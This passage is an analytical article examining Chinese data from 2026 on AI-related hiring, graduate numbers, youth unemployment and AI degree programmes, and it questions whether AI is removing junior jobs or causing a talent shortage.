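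Growth may have slowed since then. China Central Television's finance channel, quoted in 第一财经's *AI工程师月起薪可达1.8万元* (2026), reported that AI-industry positions grew 5.2% in the third quarter. The item doesn't name the platform behind the figure, so it may not be from the same series as Zhaopin's data.

A narrow category and a short period can produce a huge percentage, as with the 455% increase. According to the Shanghai government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026), that figure covers three weeks in which employers were reacting to the release of OpenClaw, an AI agent, in February. Few employers had advertised for agent developers a year earlier. If a site had 20 such postings in those weeks of 2025 and 111 in 2026, the increase would be 455%, but that would mean only 91 more postings.

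### The claim that AI jobs rose by 789%

One widely repeated figure is far larger than all of these. 凯斯 (2026), in *2026年秋招，要求应届生人均“3年工作经验”？*, wrote in October that new AI postings had risen by 789% in the first half of 2026, from one in every 40 new jobs to one in four. The article is about autumn recruitment and gives this figure just after Alibaba's and Baidu's AI shares, so a reader would naturally assume it refers to graduates.

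Maimai reported on 16 September that new AI postings in the "new economy", its term for broadly the technology-driven industries, rose by 789.47% in the seven months from January to July, according to 每日经济新闻. The figure covers postings at all levels, including those for senior engineers and managers.

The "one in 40 to one in four" figure seems to come from a different Maimai report. In March, Maimai put the AI share of new-economy openings at 26.2% for January and February 2026, up from 2.3% a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026). 观点新媒体's *脉脉人才智库发布AI人才流动报告 前7月新发AI岗位量增近8倍* (2026) reported a share of 32.62%, almost one in three, for January to July 2026.

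The two halves of the claim are also arithmetically inconsistent. If AI postings became 8.9 times as numerous while their share became ten times as large, total postings must have fallen by about 11%. But Maimai's own count of new-economy postings rose by 22.6% in the first four months, according to The Star's *Smart tech reshaping hiring trends, workplace dynamics* (2026).

The 789% figure also cannot be the growth in AI jobs for graduates. AI positions already made up 26.41% of Maimai's campus total in early 2025, and that total grew by only about 4% over the next year. Even if every campus position in 2026 had been in AI, the number of AI positions would have grown by 292%.

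Pay also suggests that graduates were a small part of this pool. The new AI jobs paid an average of 63,160 yuan (about $9,400) a month, according to 财新网's *脉脉：前7月新经济行业新发AI岗位数量增长790% 平均月薪63160元* (2026). 凯斯's own article puts the median for new graduates in core AI research and development at 25,000 to 27,000 yuan.

The two growth rates differ so much mainly because they start from different levels. AI jobs were a tiny part of new-economy postings in early 2025 but already a quarter of campus positions. The number of people doing AI work also probably grew much more slowly than the postings. Average pay for the new AI jobs rose by only 2.74%, when a ninefold increase in demand for scarce specialists should have pushed it up much further. Employers may have been adding lower-paid jobs to the category, which would hold the average down, or giving existing jobs an AI label.

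Maimai's definition could include both new jobs and existing jobs relabelled as AI. It has a category for using AI to make a business more efficient, and its pay comparisons cover AI jobs in sales, operations and human resources. But the efficiency category made up only 14.48% of the AI postings, and the rest were still at least seven times as numerous as all the AI postings of a year earlier. If relabelling explains most of the rise, technical jobs must have been relabelled too.

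Lin Fan, Maimai's founder, predicted in September that technology companies would hire "basically only AI talent" in 2027. He meant that employers would expect AI skills in every kind of job, not that they would hire only engineers. If he is right, the AI share will approach 100% and no longer show whether the jobs themselves have changed.

### How many graduates are there?

The education ministry expects 12.99 million students to graduate from Chinese universities and colleges in 2027 (王 and 王, 2026, *2027届全国普通高校毕业生规模预计1299万人*). It had forecast 12.22 million for 2025 and 12.70 million for 2026. By these forecasts, the number of graduates rose by 3.9% in 2026, slightly faster than the number of campus positions on Maimai. If Maimai were typical of the market, there would have been slightly fewer positions per graduate in 2026 than in 2025, and about 15% fewer non-AI positions per graduate.

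The large technology companies can hire only a tiny part of the class of 2027. Alibaba, Meituan and ByteDance planned to hire a combined total of about 21,000 people with Baidu, counting Baidu's plans for the class of 2025 and the other three companies' plans for the class of 2026. That is one for every 620 graduates in the class of 2027. Even if all ten companies that recruited in summer 2026 took 10,000 each, they would hire less than 0.8% of the class.

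The internet industry as a whole offers more jobs, but still few compared with the number of graduates. Ma reported that a labour ministry campaign in June 2026 led more than 5,000 internet companies to post 200,000 graduate vacancies. That equals 1.6% of the class of 2026. If 80% or 90% of graduate roles at a few famous employers are in AI, that can change what computing students prepare for, but it has little direct effect on whether most graduates find a job.

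### The labour ministry's 5.5 million positions

Employers offered a much larger number of positions at the labour ministry's autumn job fairs, 5.515 million by 13 November 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *2026年全国城市联合招聘秋招提供岗位超550万*. The ministry had held more than 10,000 fairs by then, online and in person, with 264,000 employers. That is about 21 positions per employer, and 42 for every 100 expected graduates.

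The ratio doesn't mean that 58 in every 100 will go without a job. Many students go on to further study, and others apply directly to companies or sit the civil service examination. Employers will also offer more positions in spring.

However, the ministry's total may count some jobs more than once. 央视新闻's *跨省揽才、政策托底 今年“秋招”已提供超550万个岗位* (2026) reported that in November, over 1,500 employers from Guangdong took 39,000 positions on a tour of seven universities, including Xiamen University and Fuzhou University. If the organisers of each fair counted every position on show, a single job could appear in the total seven times. The ministry doesn't explain in its announcement how it handles such repeats. The figure of 5.291 million graduates at the fairs certainly includes repeats, because it counts attendances rather than individuals.

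The fairs also show that little of the graduate market resembles Baidu's hiring. At a vocational college in Jiujiang, on the Yangtze, 320 employers offered 21,000 positions in shipbuilding, machine tools, new energy and AI. At Yanshan University in Hebei, 460 employers offered 28,000 positions. Together, the two fairs had more than twice as many positions as Alibaba, Meituan, ByteDance and Baidu had in their combined hiring plans.

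A position at a job fair is only an offer to consider applicants. The ministry hasn't published how many of the 5.515 million positions led to a contract, so its count can't show whether graduates had more jobs to go to than the year before.

### Youth unemployment

Official unemployment figures at least measure whether people have work, rather than how many jobs are advertised. In October 2026, the unemployment rate in Chinese towns and cities was 17.2% for people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, according to 东方财富网's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

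The youth unemployment rate leaves out students, so it can't show how the class of 2027 is doing. It covers young people who are working or looking for work, including many who never went to university. Graduates with a master's or doctorate are often 25 or older and appear in the next age group.

| Month (2026) | Unemployment, ages 16–24 |
|---|---|
| April | 16.3% |
| May | 15.6% |
| August | 18.9% |
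| September | 18.0% |
| October | 17.2% |

The rate usually rises in summer, when a new class enters the labour market, and falls as graduates find work. Xiao Ning, head of the statistics bureau's population and employment department, gave this explanation in 中新网's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) and added that the summer rise was smaller than in 2025. The drop after August is therefore not evidence that AI hiring improved the market.

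Youth unemployment rose from 14.9% in May 2025 to 15.6% in May 2026, a same-month comparison that avoids the seasonal problem. It rose while AI campus positions on Maimai were growing by almost half. AI hiring may have helped the people it reached, but there were too few of them to offset weakness elsewhere.

### Total employment at the large companies

A company can hire thousands of graduates and still shrink if more people leave than join. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent report how many people they employ in their filings, but the counts below end before recruitment for the class of 2027 began. ByteDance is unlisted and doesn't publish comparable accounts.

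| Company | Period | Employees at start | Employees at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | March–December 2024 | 204,891 | 194,320 | −5% |
| Alibaba | December 2024–March 2025 | 194,320 | 124,320 | −36% |
| Baidu | 2024 | 39,800 | 35,900 | −10% |
| Tencent | 2024 | 105,417 | 110,558 | +5% |

Alibaba's workforce fell by 39% in the year to March 2025. Most of the fall came in the last three months, when the company completed the sales of Sun Art, a supermarket chain, and Intime, a department store chain. Their staff left Alibaba's payroll because the businesses had new owners, not because of layoffs.

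Alibaba's headcount fell by about 10,600 in the nine months before that, which is a better guide to how far the company was cutting back. But headcount figures don't show how many people left or why, so the drop isn't a count of layoffs. It also reflects people who resigned or retired and weren't replaced.

Baidu's headcount fell by 3,900 in 2024, which is harder to attribute to selling businesses, as it sold nothing on the scale of Sun Art that year. The graduates it planned to recruit that autumn, most of whom would start in 2025, were too few to reverse the drop even if nobody else had left.

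Tencent grew over the same period, so there was no general collapse in employment at the large internet companies. The statistics bureau's spokesman, Fu Linghui, said employment in telecommunications, software and IT services had clearly increased in August 2026 (滕, 2026, *国家统计局：8月全国城镇不包含在校生16-24岁劳动力失业率18.9%*). Fu gave no number, and the sector includes many companies besides these four.

At Alibaba, the 7,000 openings for the class of 2026 equaled 5.6% of the workforce that remained after the sales. If one employee in twenty leaves each year, the company needs about 6,200 new people to stay the same size. Filling those openings could therefore replace departing staff with graduates trained in AI while barely increasing the total number of jobs.

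## Is AI removing the junior jobs?

AI has probably reduced hiring for some beginner jobs in China, but researchers haven't yet separated its effect from that of a weak economy well enough to say how many. The claim is that companies need fewer beginners because AI now does the routine coding, copywriting, design and customer support that beginners used to do. To test this, researchers need to estimate how many beginners the same companies would have hired without AI. They can't estimate that from the 12% fall in non-AI campus positions on Maimai, because the figure has no comparison group.

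Most studies compare occupations by exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. Programmers and accountants score high, and delivery riders score low. If AI is replacing people, hiring should fall further in the high-scoring occupations once companies can use language models. But the scores don't show whether any employer uses AI.

### Evidence from Chinese job advertisements

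Recruitment platforms have reported declines in several of the jobs the claim covers. Li Qiang, a vice president of Zhaopin, said that openings in editing, customer service and visual interaction had shrunk since ChatGPT's release, according to Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026). Coding fits the claim less well, since Boss Zhipin's postings for software engineers were still growing in early 2026.

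He and Li's *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化* (2026) is the Chinese study that comes closest to testing the claim. They used 7,339 Zhaopin job advertisements from 2022 and 2023 to compare occupations with higher and lower exposure to AI before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. After the release, the number of people sought per advertisement fell by about 13% for each extra point of exposure, on a scale that ran from −1.8 to 1.9 in their sample. The fall was 20% in routine occupations, such as clerical work and basic customer service, and 7% in the others.

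Almost all of the fall came from jobs that asked for no experience or less than a year. In routine occupations, these jobs fell by about 25% per point of exposure. For jobs that required at least a year, the estimates add up to a rise of about 3%. This is the pattern to expect if AI replaces beginners in particular.

The timing is a serious problem, however, because China dropped most of its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, the first month that He and Li count as "after ChatGPT". Restaurants, shops and factories could hire freely again, and much of their work has low exposure to AI. Office hiring would have looked weak by comparison even if no company had used AI. He and Li checked that exposed and unexposed occupations followed similar trends before December, but this can't rule out the effect of a second event in the same month.

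The sample is also small, and it leaves out internships and campus recruitment, the two routes most graduates use. Because the study measures the number of openings in each advertisement, it would miss a change in how many advertisements employers posted.

Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, used a similar method on more than 550,000 Zhaopin advertisements by listed companies, from January 2022 to March 2024. They found no significant change in the share of hiring that went to more exposed occupations, but employers became more demanding. In an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another, advertised pay rose by 330 yuan a month more, required education by 0.3 years more and required experience by 0.1 years more.

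A tenth of a year is about five weeks, which wouldn't keep many beginners out. The average could hide larger increases in some jobs, but the result gives little support to the idea that listed companies had stopped hiring beginners by early 2024. The study covers only about a year of language models in China and only listed companies, which tend to be large. Private companies accounted for the fall that He and Li found in routine jobs, so the difference in employers may partly explain the different results.

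### Larger and newer data

Two newer studies follow the market into 2026. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 752.6 million advertisements from five platforms, and ShanghaiTech University's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) draws on 743 million. Both sort the text into 65,200 standard phrases and report the same main estimate, so they almost certainly share a database and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

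That estimate compares the last quarter of 2023 with January to April 2026. An occupation whose exposure was 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, lost about 12% more of its share of postings. Exposure accounts for only about 6% of the differences between occupations. Chen and colleagues also found that postings shifted away from exposed work even when they left out property, construction and software, which had slumps of their own. They still conclude that the pattern is as consistent with a business cycle as with AI.

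In ShanghaiTech University's report, the link between exposure to AI and falling demand was strongest for jobs requiring one to three years' experience (a slope of −0.25) and almost disappeared at five to ten years (−0.05). By pay, the link was strongest at 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, while demand for exposed jobs paying above 12,000 yuan rose. The report calls people with one to three years' experience newcomers, but most graduates looking for a first job have less than that.

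The university also estimated how far demand for exposed occupations had fallen behind demand for the least exposed on-site jobs since late 2023.

| Year | Gap in that year's demand | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 30.1% | 10.1% |
| 2026 (to April) | 16.9% | 15.1% |

The cumulative gap equals about 13.59 million advertisements. The report presents this as the effect of AI after removing the economic cycle, but the method removes only what affects office and on-site jobs equally. Ride-hailing drivers, who have very low exposure to AI, saw their share of all postings rise by 0.45 percentage points while their advertised pay fell by 26.5%. More openings at much lower pay could mean that people who had lost other work were turning to driving. A weak economy would then widen the gap even if AI had no effect.

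Other details in the report suggest that more than AI was involved. Among its 32 example occupations, general factory workers lost the most share, 1.67 points, although their exposure is low. In some industries, employers cut hiring in 2025 by more than the share of tasks that language models could do. The report attributes this to panic, but another cause of reduced hiring could also explain it. In its reading guide, ShanghaiTech University calls the evidence descriptive and warns that a correlation doesn't identify a cause.

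### The PwC barometer

PwC's yearly AI Jobs Barometer tracks job postings in many countries. The mainland China edition is *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026), and two of the three contacts it lists are in PwC's consulting business. PwC sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if companies believe that AI is transforming their workforce, although its mainland figures are rather mixed.

By 2025, job postings had fallen to 53% of their 2018 level in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI and risen to 116% in the least exposed quarter. This gap is weaker evidence that AI is removing junior jobs than it appears, because the comparison starts four years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, the regulatory crackdown on internet companies and the property slump.

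According to PwC, however, postings in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI rose from 4.4 million in 2024 to 4.6 million in 2025, while postings in the less exposed groups fell. ShanghaiTech estimates that exposed jobs fell furthest behind in 2025. The two use different sources and exposure scores, and PwC's data cover finance, professional services and technology better than informal work. Even so, if the direction of change in 2025 depends on the database, neither result is strong evidence on its own.

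PwC found that the junior jobs most exposed to AI are seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills that employers traditionally expected of senior staff, such as leadership and strategic thinking. It calls this change "seniorisation". Worldwide, exposed entry-level jobs that require such skills have grown by 35% since 2019, while other entry-level jobs have declined.

Both figures are global, and the mainland analysis has no separate result for junior jobs. The ratio also doesn't show how common the leadership requirement is. If 1% of the least exposed junior jobs required leadership, seven times that share would still be only 7%.

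For mainland China, PwC counted the skills that became common in each occupation's job postings between 2019 and 2025. The quarter of occupations most exposed to AI averaged 298 new skills each, compared with 106 for the least exposed quarter. PwC acknowledges that part of this difference arises because occupations with more postings have more chances to mention a new skill. The count shows that exposed work is changing faster, but it covers jobs at every level, so it is not evidence that beginners face higher requirements.

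### Employers' accounts in October 2026

Journalists have described substitution that these statistics can't measure directly. 凯斯, writing for Phoenix Weekly (凤凰WEEKLY) in October, reported that one company had hired five interns the year before and replaced those places with a single AI position in 2026. Another had halved its recruitment budget and spent the savings on running AI agents. The founder of an AI business said the company now hardly hired anyone with a year's experience or less.

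Other employers raised their requirements. An advertisement for a job writing proposals first asked for up to three years' experience, then for more than five. One machine-vision internship required at least three years of practical coding experience, which few students could have.

The article names none of these employers and doesn't explain how the writer chose them. The writer may have favored cases like the company that replaced five interns because they make a better story than unchanged hiring. The examples show that some employers made these decisions and, at least in the case of the agents, deliberately moved money from hiring to AI, but they don't show how common this was.

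### Young workers in other countries

The best-known foreign study, by economists at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, uses payroll records covering more than 26 million US workers. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with their peers in less exposed ones. *AI and Entry-Level Jobs* (Laurent, 2026) reports that employment in the exposed group is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. The gap was 15% in the earlier results. Payroll records are better evidence of employment than job advertisements because they count people at work.

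*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a gap of this kind can appear without a fall in the number of young people employed. If exposed occupations stayed at 100 young workers while a comparison group grew from 100 to 123, the exposed group would be about 19% behind.

Some researchers have compared companies that use AI with companies that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied US companies' job postings and workers' CVs from 2015 to 2025. They found that hiring rates for junior staff dropped after 2023 at companies that had adopted generative AI, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The newest study of this type, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), finds that companies using AI coding assistants hired fewer early-career workers from outside, while departures did not increase. It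 also cites earlier studies that found no effect on employment, or faster growth.

These comparisons test the claim much more directly, because they look at companies that have adopted AI. But companies choose whether to adopt it, and one already planning to spend less on staff may buy AI tools and hire fewer beginners for the same reason.

Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks the pattern is global. She says in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that companies prefer to freeze or reduce outside hiring rather than dismiss existing staff. Overall unemployment can then stay stable while new graduates find fewer openings.

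The effect in China may differ in size from the American one. Chinese graduates cost less to employ, so replacing one with AI saves less money. Chinese companies mostly use different models from American companies, and they adopted them at different times. A hiring freeze could also do more harm in China, where a graduate who misses the yearly hiring season may not get a second chance.

The same job title, such as sales representative or administrative assistant, may also cover different tasks in China and the United States. Li and Wang (2026), in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, report that Zhang and her colleagues built exposure scores from about 1.25 million Chinese job advertisements and found them similar but not identical to American scores. The studies by He and Li and by Liao and colleagues both relied mainly on scores developed in the United States.

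### What else could reduce junior hiring?

Weak demand, cost-cutting, a mature internet market and earlier over-hiring could each reduce the number of beginners companies hire. Comparing beginners with experienced staff isn't enough to identify the cause, because any company that stops recruiting hurts newcomers most while its existing staff keep their jobs. However, where and when hiring falls should depend on the cause.

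| Explanation | Where junior hiring should fall most | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Exposed jobs at companies that use AI | After the company adopts it |
| Weak demand | Industries with falling sales, in exposed and unexposed jobs | During the downturn, with a recovery afterwards |
| Cost-cutting | Across a company's departments, including AI | When budgets shrink |
| A mature internet market | Internet companies, especially older products | Gradually, starting before ChatGPT |
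| Earlier over-hiring | Companies that expanded fastest in 2020 and 2021 | From 2022 until staff numbers settle |

The timing of the first cuts favours explanations other than AI, because ByteDance and Alibaba began cutting back in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Both companies' graduate hiring plans then grew again up to the class of 2026, while AI was getting much better at writing code. AI may have limited this growth, but it did not prevent it.

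There is also good evidence of cost-cutting. Mainland job postings that required AI skills fell from 766,000 in 2022 to 368,000 in 2023, which PwC attributes mainly to companies shifting from expansion to saving money. Companies that were cutting beginners mainly because AI could replace them would have had little reason to halve their recruitment of people with AI skills at the same time.

Hiring for sales jobs suggests that weak demand mattered as well. Their share of Chinese postings was more than five percentage points lower in the first half of 2024 than in 2022, according to a report covered by China Daily. This was a larger fall than in software, administration or finance. The report classes sales as highly exposed to language models, but companies also need fewer salespeople when customers buy less. Industrial restructuring may also have contributed, according to the report.

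Higher entry requirements don't prove that AI is removing junior jobs either. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that employers ask for more when workers are plentiful and less when they are scarce, even within the same company and job title. China's graduating classes are growing and youth unemployment was higher in May 2026 than a year before, so employers could have become choosier without AI.

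The most convincing test would follow individual Chinese companies before and after they adopted AI, and compare their hiring of beginners and experienced recruits in both exposed and unexposed jobs. If hiring fell mainly for beginners in exposed jobs, and only after adoption, the other explanations could not easily account for it. None of the Chinese studies described here does this. Li and Wang, who reviewed the research in August 2026, list better measures of actual AI use and the effects on young and junior workers among the topics that still need study.

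If sales and profits recovered but companies still hired few beginners for jobs exposed to AI, weak demand and cost-cutting would become much less plausible explanations. Over-hiring would too, because the surplus staff of 2021 can't explain low recruitment indefinitely.

### Are jobs with many tasks safer?

Ma reported that professors at the University of Hong Kong argue that "messy jobs", which span many different tasks, are better protected from AI. This helps explain why two jobs with similar exposure to AI can have different futures. A customer service agent who only answers standard questions has little left to do once a chatbot answers them, but one who also calms angry customers, arranges repairs and tells engineers about recurring faults can spend the time saved on those tasks.

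Economic models support part of this argument. Li and Wang describe one by Hampole and colleagues in which a company needs fewer people in an occupation when AI can do more of the occupation's important tasks. But if those tasks are concentrated in one part of the job, workers can move their effort to the other parts, which offsets some of the drop in demand for workers and may cancel it.

If AI takes over a job's simple supporting tasks, the remaining work depends more on judgement and experience, which can protect the job but also make it harder for a beginner to get. In a model by Autor and Thompson, also described by Li and Wang, pay in such an occupation may rise while employment falls, because fewer people are qualified to do the remaining work. New staff often learned the job by doing the simple tasks. A company that gives all those tasks to AI saves money now, but may later have trouble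 finding experienced people.

ShanghaiTech University reports that Chinese employers are combining duties. The most frequent of the fast-growing combinations, improving a manufacturing process while also managing quality, appeared 171,480 times across 465 occupations. But Chen and colleagues found that, by April 2026, the occupations that remained had not systematically dropped the tasks AI does best. Work exposed to AI had declined almost entirely because employers advertised fewer jobs in the occupations that contained a lot of it.

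## Is China short of AI graduates?

China is probably short of experienced engineers in some AI fields, but there is little evidence of a general shortage of AI graduates. A company that has stopped training beginners may struggle to find an engineer with five years' experience while rejecting most of the students who apply.

The main evidence for a shortage is the ratio of vacancies to job seekers on recruitment platforms. Global Times reported that Zhaopin had 2.24 AI engineer vacancies per job seeker in the second quarter of 2026. *AI发展迈上快车道 上半年相关招聘职位同比增长超10%* (张 and 应, 2026) reports a ratio of 2.62 for the first half of the year, and 8.2 at carmakers.

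Some of Maimai's ratios are higher still. *Spring Recruitment Shows Surging Demand for Talent in AI Roles* gives seven positions per candidate for high-performance computing engineers, who make large groups of machines run demanding programs quickly. Maimai also reported severe shortages of two kinds of engineers who work on robots and self-driving vehicles. SLAM engineers write software that lets a machine map its surroundings and locate itself, and planning and control engineers write software that controls how it moves.

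| Platform and period (2026) | Job | Openings per job seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Zhaopin, April–June | AI engineer | 2.24 |
| Zhaopin, January–June | AI engineer | 2.62 |
| Zhaopin, January–June | AI engineer in carmaking | 8.2 |
| Maimai, January–February | High-performance computing, SLAM, and planning and control engineers | 4 to 7 |

McKinsey has projected that China could be short of up to 4 million AI professionals by 2030 (Zou, 2026, *Universities cater to AI study demand*). That figure is the top of a range and isn't limited to graduates, so it can't show whether the class of 2027 is too small.

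### How a ratio can exaggerate a shortage

A platform calculates such a ratio by dividing the number of openings for a job by the number of people looking for that job on its site. It has to decide whether to count an advertisement for ten people as one opening or ten, and whether to count everyone who names the job in a profile as a job seeker or only those who apply. Neither Global Times nor 张 and 应 explain Zhaopin's rules.

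Employers often advertise the same job on several sites, which can make workers seem scarce when they aren't. Suppose a city has 100 AI jobs and 100 engineers who want them. If every employer advertises on the same two sites, and half the engineers use one site and half the other, each site has 100 jobs and 50 job seekers. Both sites would report two vacancies per person, close to Zhaopin's 2.24, although there is a job for everyone.

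The same job can also appear several times in one database. ShanghaiTech University removed duplicates from its job records before analysing them. The reports on Zhaopin's and Maimai's ratios don't mention whether the platforms did the same.

Platforms also don't count students who apply elsewhere, and many apply through a company's own website. Some of the strongest don't need to search, because AI companies recruit postgraduates from Tsinghua and Peking universities at academic conferences and competitions before they graduate, 第一财经日报 reported. If a company also advertises those jobs on a platform, the platform counts the vacancy but not the student who will fill it.

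Other people could do the work but are looking for jobs under a different title. Data analysts are increasingly moving into AI engineering, and automation and electrical engineering are among the ten most common degrees of Zhaopin's applicants for AI engineer jobs, according to 凤凰网科技. This may especially affect the carmaking ratio, because an engineer at an internet company might be willing to work on self-driving cars, but Zhaopin may count that person under the internet industry.

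Many of the openings require experience, which is the main problem for new graduates. *Major Tech Giants Launch Recruitment Drives Targeting Tens of Thousands* shows that Maimai's ratios come from a report on mid-level and senior "social recruitment", the Chinese term for hiring people with work experience. It also reports that new positions for people with less than a year's experience fell by about 20%. The ratio of seven openings per experienced computing engineer therefore doesn't show a shortage of graduates.

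Zhaopin's ratio covers both beginners and experienced staff, so it can hide a large difference between them. A site with 262 openings and 100 job seekers would match Zhaopin's half-year ratio of 2.62. If 20% of the openings were for graduates, close to the share Epoch AI found at six Chinese AI developers, graduates would have about 52 openings. If half the job seekers were graduates, there would be about one opening for each graduate and more than four for each experienced applicant.

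Ratios can also understate a shortage, because some advertisements are for several people and some job seekers lack the skills for the jobs they want. But the platforms sell recruitment services, so they benefit when employers believe candidates are hard to find.

### Is the shortage getting worse?

Changes over time are more reliable than the ratios, because a platform's data can still show a change if it counts duplicates every year. In Zhaopin's AI industry data for the first half of 2026, positions grew by 10.6% and job seekers by 10.5%, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Positions for AI engineers grew faster, by 19.3%, but 张 and 应 don't say how much the number of people looking for those positions grew.

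The shortage of AI engineers may have eased during the spring. If Zhaopin calculated its quarterly and half-year ratios in the same way, and the number of job seekers was the same in both quarters, the ratio fell from about 3.0 in the first quarter to 2.24 in the second. The drop could be seasonal, since employers advertise heavily after the Spring Festival holiday.

Liepin has clearer evidence that young people are entering the field quickly. 凤凰网教育's *AI人才争夺战进入“软硬融合”时代* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

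| AI industry on Liepin | Growth |
|---|---|
| New job postings | 21.08% |
| Active candidates, all ages | 40.20% |
| Active candidates under 25 | 109.87% |
| Active candidates aged 30 to 35 | 12.57% |

New postings per active candidate therefore fell by about 14%. The number of candidates under 25 more than doubled, while the number aged 30 to 35 grew more slowly than the postings. This is consistent with beginners becoming plentiful while experienced people remain scarce. However, Liepin may simply have attracted more young users, and active candidates aren't necessarily qualified.

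Average pay for new AI jobs on Maimai rose slowly, which also gives little sign of a shortage at every level. Pay for the same job in both years would be better evidence.

### Guo Tao's view

The investor Guo Tao told Chen that the industry's talent shortage does not extend to every level. He thinks the supply of hands-on engineers has fallen behind demand in deploying models, building agents and tuning computing systems to get more work out of the same chips.

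Students can learn the theory behind these jobs at university, but they rarely get to run a system with thousands of users or machines. If Guo is right, a new AI degree would ease the shortage only if it gave students that kind of practice.

Lin Fan, the founder of Maimai, largely agrees. He argued that most companies need people who can build agents or make them part of everyday work, not highly paid researchers who develop the underlying models. 每日经济新闻 reported that in Maimai's data for January to July 2026, application development made up 61% of AI positions and core technology 25%. Positions for "forward-deployed engineers", who install and adapt AI systems at a customer's workplace, rose to 16 times their number a year earlier.

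These numbers support Lin's description of demand, but they don't prove a shortage, because how common a job is doesn't determine how hard it is to fill.

Lin suggests judging people's AI ability by whether they can get an agent to work on its own for more than an hour. He argues that this requires them to define a goal, set limits and have the agent check its own results. In Maimai's August survey, 27% of respondents had run an agent for at least an hour. Skilled users would look scarce by Lin's test, but it is a poor measure of how many engineers a company could hire. An agent can run for an hour and produce bad work, and how long it runs also depends on the model and the task.

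Other evidence suggests that Guo's list is too narrow. High-performance computing fits his description of tuning computing systems, but SLAM and vehicle control don't fit any of his three categories. Liepin also gave algorithm engineers the highest score on its scarcity index, 2.64, even though postings for them grew by only 13%, compared with 41% for hardware engineers and 77% for system architects, who design how the parts of a system fit together.

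Guo's broader point, that the shortage varies by level, has better support. Liepin and Tsinghua University divided AI workers into four levels. People at the lowest level use existing tools and templates, and those at the next can complete an AI project for one business need without help. 智东西 reported that demand had moved towards the middle and senior levels since the third quarter of 2025, and that demand at the top level had doubled in two years, but few new graduates could start there.

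### How many AI students are there?

More than 600 Chinese universities had launched undergraduate AI programmes by 2026, compared with 35 approved in 2018, according to Zou. At least 90 of the universities in the state's "Double First-Class" programme have a school or college of AI.

The number of AI graduates has probably grown more slowly than one would expect from the number of programmes. MyCOS, an education research institute, noted that universities often create AI schools by combining existing programmes in computing, big data and automation. Graduates of an AI school may therefore have taken much the same courses that a computing department offered before.

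The count of universities also doesn't show how many students each one admits. New technical degrees can be small. The University of Science and Technology Beijing planned to admit 30 students in the first year of its integrated circuit design degree, according to China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026). If 600 AI programmes each admitted 30 to 100 students a year, they would produce 18,000 to 60,000 graduates a year. Alibaba, Meituan, ByteDance and Baidu together planned to hire about 21,000 graduates a year for all kinds of work.

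Employers with too few applicants from AI programmes can also choose from graduates in computing, software engineering and big data. These courses, together with AI courses, produce most of China's AI and data engineers, according to Zhaopin data reported in 钛媒体's *智联招聘：人工智能、数据工程师以三成招聘增速领跑高增长职业* (2026).

China's leading universities, those in the Double First-Class programme, will expand undergraduate admissions by more than 100,000 between 2026 and 2030, according to 环球网's *多所本科高校宣布扩招 AI智能类成新增专业风口* (2026). The article lists increases for 2026 at 13 universities, which total 3,090 places, including 600 at Southeast University and 400 at Xidian University.

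Only some of the extra places are in AI. The University of Science and Technology Beijing is dividing its 90 new places among AI, integrated circuits and new materials. China Agricultural University is adding 320, but its priorities range from computer science to veterinary medicine and companion animal care.

### New degrees and compulsory AI courses

The education ministry's 2026 catalogue of undergraduate degrees added 38 subjects, including AI for business. It also created a category for interdisciplinary degrees, with 15 subjects. Eleven, such as future robotics, were already in the catalogue, and four were new, 经济参考报 reported. The new ones include brain-computer science and embodied intelligence, which is AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Nine universities received approval to offer embodied intelligence degrees.

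In April 2026, the ministry and four other government departments issued an "AI + education" action plan. They want every university student to learn about AI in a general foundation course, with textbooks suited to different subjects. Some universities had similar plans. Ningbo University requires every major to offer at least one course that combines its subject with AI, and Fudan University aims to reach all its undergraduates and postgraduates.

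A general course can reach students much sooner than a new degree, because universities can teach it to people who have already enrolled. It is more likely to produce accountants or designers who can use AI than engineers who can tune a computing cluster. It could help fill the "AI+X" jobs that Alibaba advertises, but it would do little about the shortages Guo describes.

Fang Fuquan, the president of Capital Normal University, worries that universities may neglect mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities in their hurry to teach AI. He argues that a subject few people study today may flourish in a few years. Employers' current shortages don't reliably predict which subjects will do so, because companies advertise for the skills they need now.

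### Postgraduate places

Fewer people are applying for master's degrees, but AI courses have become harder to get into. For the 2027 entrance examination, to be held on 19 and 20 December 2026, 3.47 million people registered, according to 教育部's *2027年全国硕士研究生招生考试报名人数为347万* (2026). That was 1.27 million (27%) below the peak. 第一财经日报 reported that the number of applicants per place in AI-related subjects reached a new high at several universities, but it gave no figures for any of them.

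Students have a practical reason to apply, since employers ask for a master's degree for many AI jobs. Some may also be postponing a difficult job search, but that alone would not explain why AI is gaining popularity while the total falls.

The supply of AI graduates grows only when universities add places or more students complete their courses. More competition for places doesn't necessarily lead to either. If a university has 50 places and its applicants increase from 500 to 1,000, it still trains 50 students.

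### When will the new students graduate?

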